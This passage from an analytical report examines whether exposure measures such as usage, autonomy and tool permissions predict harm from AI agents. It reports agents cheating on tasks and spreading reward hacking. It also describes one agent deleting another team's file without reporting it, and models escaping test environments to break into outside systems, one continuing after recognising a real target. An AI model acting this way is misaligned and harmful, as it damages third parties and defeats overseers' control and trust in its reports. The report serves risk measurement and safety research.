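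The method did worse with deliberate attacks. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce their attempts and nobody reports the ones that fail. Prompt injection against agents would be hard to classify for the same reason.

### Incidents and usage from 2023 to 2025

In the index by Trout and colleagues, AI use grew about 19-fold while incidents grew less than fourfold. An advantage of the index is that it measures use and incidents with different data. For use, they averaged figures on Gemini and ChatGPT users, ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on models, which they counted twice. For incidents, they averaged entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on matters such as banned accounts and removed content.

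The index was recalculated with one or two sources left out to check whether one source drove the result. Incidents per unit of use fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception relied only on the two companies' disclosures, which were incomplete for 2023. With one source left out, incidents per unit of use in 2025 were between 11% and 31% of their 2023 level.

This check can't detect an error that affects most of the sources. Trout and colleagues suspect that failures increasingly go unreported as AI becomes routine, which would make the ratio fall even if AI were no safer. Other errors inflate the ratio. A company that invests more in moderation finds more violations, and a banned account may represent harm that the company prevented. The usage figures mostly describe consumers, so they are weak evidence about businesses' agents.

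As with road traffic, the studies' figures imply an elasticity. It is the logarithm of the factor by which harm grew, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which exposure grew.

| Comparison | Growth in exposure | Growth in recorded or estimated harm | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations about self-harm, 2024 to 2025 | × 3 | × 1.7 | 0.46 |
| Trout and colleagues' full index, 2023 to 2025 | × 19.3 | × 3.8 | 0.45 |
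| AI Incident Database against business spending, 2023 to 2025 | × 25 | × 2.2 | 0.24 |
| OpenAI's moderation figures against ChatGPT messages, 2024 to 2025 | × 5.8 | × 5.1 | 0.93 |

All four values are below 1, so harm seems to have grown more slowly than use. But the highest value by far comes from the only comparison in which one company, OpenAI, supplied both numbers. Its moderation figures grew almost as fast as its number of messages, either because harm per message hardly fell or because OpenAI got better at finding violations. The four values vary so widely that forecasting next year's harm from growth in use would be unwise.

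An inspector also needs to know whether the larger of two deployments in the same year does more harm, but cannot tell from any of these figures. The answer depends heavily on how the models differ.

### A 78-fold difference between models

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. In one of the tracker's tests, the company ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the share of runs in which the agent cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a 78-fold difference.

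Cheating here means fooling the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The table combines three of Gray Swan's rates with invented numbers of runs.

| Illustration: the agent's model | Runs per month | Cheating rate in the test | Runs with cheating |
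|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 50,000 | 0.8% | 400 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 10,000 | 8.0% | 800 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2,000 | 62.8% | 1,256 |

Ranking these agents by number of runs would reverse the correct order. If real hazard rates varied as much as these, an inspector could rely on run counts alone only when one deployment had more than 78 times as many runs as another.

Most pairs of deployments are less extreme. The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so none of them can have a rate above the 8.0% of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Their rates differ at most tenfold. In the correlation formula, σh would be much smaller for companies choosing among those seven models than for companies choosing among all 20.

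The inspector can also look up which model an agent uses and multiply the agent's number of runs by that model's test rate. This takes little extra work and would have put the three agents in the table in the right order, provided that the test rates are informative about real deployments.

### From cheating in tests to harm in use

There are good reasons to doubt that cheating in tests translates directly into harm in deployment. An agent that handles refunds may rarely face situations where cheating would help it, and it may be subject to safeguards that the test lacked. A lot of cheating also harms nobody, as when an agent fakes the result of a check on work that happens to be correct.

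The same model can also behave very differently in different settings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Cheating spread even when it was rejected, with 34% of agents cheating after they saw an AI reviewer reject a teammate's attempt.

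Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. Two companies could therefore run the same model the same number of times and have very different hazard rates if only one lets its agents read each other's work.

User complaints give some idea of how often misbehaviour does damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 reports that users posted about their agents. About 41% describe no real damage, 38% a loss that the user could recover, 17% real harm and 3% irreversible or critical harm. Only 6% concern cheating of the kind in Gray Swan's test, while 17% concern destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them. People are probably also more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a harmless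 shortcut, so the true share of misbehaviour that does no damage may be higher. The collection also lacks a total number of agent uses to compare the reports against.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the opposing view that small-scale cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. This could be true even if the rate of cheating in tests differs from the rate of harm in real use. A model that cheats in 60% of test runs might do harm in 0.06% of real ones, and a model that cheats in 1% might do harm in 0.001%. The test would still rank the two models correctly by risk. Nobody has yet compared the tracker's rates with later harm, so it isn't known whether the ranking holds in practice.

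### Break-ins during laboratory tests

In 2026, several AI laboratories discovered that models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. These incidents are hard to capture with indicators based on use, because the tests had no customers.

According to Willison (2026), an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to its test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Willison writes that the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and that OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. Ten days later, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found more affected organisations than it first announced.

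OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the search found three occasions on which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

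The earliest of these three cases dated from April, so Anthropic learned of it about three months later. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026).

The search also missed a fourth break-in, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found it in August while preparing records for an outside review. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

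The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave a model internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists this case with the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic and one at Meta that Reuters reported.

How many of these cases caused harm depends on how harm is defined. Every Anthropic case involved unauthorised access to someone else's system. In one of the first three, the model entered a live database, and in another it published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data in those three, so a researcher would count three harmful events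 if every intrusion qualifies, but none if only lasting damage does.

The choice of denominator matters even more. Three cases in the 141,006 runs of the first search is about 1 in 47,000, while four cases in 481 million records is about 1 in 120 million. A laboratory planning a new test would need to know how often a model breaks into a real system when it has instructions to attack and a working internet connection. Neither figure gives that rate, because only some of these runs met both conditions.

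Models also reacted differently to similar situations. CyberScoop reports that one of Anthropic's models recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. A second noticed the signs but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later tested two newer models in a replica of one case, and they took harmful actions much less often, though still at rates Anthropic called concerning. But AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, so a laboratory can't assume that its next model will be safer at the same exposure.

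### Scoring the five indicators

The table shows what each indicator would probably have revealed about Anthropic's tests beforehand.

| Indicator | What it would have shown | Warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment breadth | One laboratory and its testing partner | No |
| Autonomy level | Models that worked without anyone approving each step | Yes, along with all similar tests |
| Tool permissions | On paper, no internet access; in practice, an open connection | Only if someone had checked the connection |
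| Transaction volume | No payments, and few runs compared with a commercial product | No |
| Population affected | Nobody outside the laboratory | No |

The three indicators that depend on customers or volume would have ranked these tests near the bottom. The autonomy indicator would have flagged them. Anthropic found the intrusions only by searching its logs, so nobody can have been approving each step. But that indicator would also have flagged nearly all of the 141,006 runs, of which six led to an intrusion.

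Tool permissions would have measured exposure better in some cases than in others. In AISI's case, a list of permissions would have included internet access because AISI had granted it. In Anthropic's case, only testing the connection would have revealed the access, much as only searching the files would have revealed PocketOS's token. In OpenAI's case, even testing the connection might have failed, because the models escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about.

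The laboratories had told the models to attack something and had switched off the safeguards that their commercial products have. Both facts raised the hazard rate, but none of the five indicators covers either. A checklist for such tests should include both.

In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the security executive Kok Tin Gan argues that control of AI increasingly depends on what authority a system has and which actions need approval. The scores above fit that view but are weak evidence for it, because hindsight makes it easy to pick the indicator that would have given a warning, and the analysis includes only tests that went wrong. If hundreds of laboratories ran models with equally wide access and had no incidents, wide access would be a much poorer predictor than it appears in the table. Checking this would require a list of tests with similarly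 wide access and a search of their logs as thorough as Anthropic's second one.

Commercial deployments are also missing from the comparison. The laboratories found these cases because they keep complete records and searched them. Few ordinary companies have searched their agents' logs this way, which may partly explain why many break-ins are known from tests but few from products.

### Why the Agent Incident Registry gives no rates

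The registry by Kumar and colleagues seems to avoid this problem because it covers many kinds of agents and records their autonomy. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, the share involving actual harm rises steeply with autonomy.

| Autonomy in the event | Records | Share that came from real attacks or failures | Share with actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
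| Needs approval for consequential actions | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| Partly autonomous | 169 | 31% | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 56% | 54% |

The last column appears to reflect mainly how each event became public, so it does not show that full autonomy makes harm almost seven times as likely. Most records about assistants come from researchers who found a weakness and reported it, which rarely involves harm, while most records about fully autonomous systems come from real attacks or failures, which nearly always do (see the third column).

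Kumar and colleagues checked this by recalculating the shares in their full catalogue as if every autonomy level had the same mix of sources. The shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear trend. Some of the groups contain only one or two records, so the calculation doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless either.

Even with a perfect mix of sources, the registry would not include the number of runs each type of system completes. Suppose assistants complete a billion runs for every million by fully autonomous agents. If both had the same number of harmful records, the agents' rate of harm per run would be a thousand times higher, but the registry would show no difference.

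The registry also can't be used to test whether permissions track harm, because the sources didn't establish what tool access the agent had in any of the 487 records. Information on whether the action was reversible is too sparse to use, and whether a safeguard worked is unknown for 390 records. Stein's data on public tools describe what agents could do but don't link any tool to later harm. The registry is more useful for deciding what to test. For example, it includes 92 failures without an attacker, a type that a widely used set of 1,054 prompt-injection tests doesn't cover.

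### What a sound test would need

A study that followed a large group of deployments over time could settle whether exposure predicts harm. Researchers would record each deployment's exposure at the start of a year and measure the harm over the following months. They would choose deployments without regard to past incidents, so that the group includes agents that never cause harm. They would also include small deployments with wide access, like those in the laboratory tests.

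The researchers would also have to publish the exact units and formulas for the five indicators before anyone looks at the outcomes. Each indicator can take several forms, such as runs, tool calls or active users. If the versions are independent, a researcher who tests 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks significant at the 5% level, even if none of them predicts the outcomes. The permissions indicator should count the permissions an agent can reach, as found by a standard search of files and network connections.

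All participants would need the same definition of a harmful event. It could include, for instance, any loss above €100, exposure of personal data, or unauthorised access to an outside system. Cheating and near misses are worth recording separately, to test whether they predict losses. The definition must also include a rule for counting repeated events, since four of Anthropic's six problem runs affected the same organisation.

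Detection has to be equally thorough everywhere, which is hard to achieve. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares audits of models on cybersecurity tasks. One audit found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, another in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis's own in 37.1% of successful runs. The audits differed in their models and denominators, but also in their effort. Kouremetis checked 1,518 runs individually. The US standards agency NIST says its cheating figures show what its current tool detects, and it makes no absolute claim about any model. AISI treats its own figures as lower bounds.

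Large companies probably have better logs and more auditors than small ones. If each company searched for incidents in its own deployments, the deployments with the most exposure would have the most reported harm even if harm and exposure were unrelated. The study should instead use auditors who don't know the exposure scores and have them audit every deployment in the same way.

Acting on the indicators during the study would also distort the result. If inspectors visited every high-scoring deployment and fixed what they found, those deployments would do less harm, and a good indicator would look useless. The researchers could keep the scores sealed until the study ends, or inspect a random half of the high-scoring deployments and compare the two halves. Serious dangers would still need to be fixed at once, and the researchers would need to record those fixes in the data.

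The indicators would then compete with model evaluations, which are already available and need no data on use. The study could compare three forecasts:

- the failure rate of the deployment's model in a test such as Gray Swan's
- the exposure indicators alone
- exposure multiplied by the test failure rate

A simple way to score each ranking is by the share of later harm that occurs in its top tenth, as in the research on railway crossings. Exposure has incremental validity if a forecast that combines it with the model test is more accurate than the model test alone. The comparison needs deployments that use several different models, because a model test gives the same score to every deployment of the same model and would be too easy to beat. A stricter comparison would use a test of each complete agent with its own tools and safeguards, as Trout and colleagues propose for insurance.

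The number of deployments needed depends on how strong the effect is. The figures assume that researchers split the deployments into equal halves with high and low exposure scores, and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level. The last column also assumes an average of 0.1 harmful events per deployment during the study.

| Illustration: harmful events in the high half compared with the low half | Events needed in total | Deployments needed |
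|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as many | About 200 | 2,000 |
| Twice as many | About 70 | 700 |
| Three times as many | About 30 | 300 |

Showing that exposure is a better risk indicator than a model test would take more events, because the difference is likely to be smaller. The table also assumes that events are independent. If one faulty update caused 40 of the 70 events, those 40 would provide little more information than a single event, so the study should run long enough to include several updates from each supplier.

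Insurers are well placed to run such a study because they can collect exposure data and claims for the same customers, including those who never claim. They would also need audits, since customers only claim for losses they notice and decide to report. Even a large insurer would see mostly small and medium losses, so the study could test whether exposure predicts those, but not whether it predicts the rarest disasters. A good forecast of small losses would not guarantee a good forecast of large ones, just as a good forecast of minor aviation accidents does not guarantee a good forecast of deaths.
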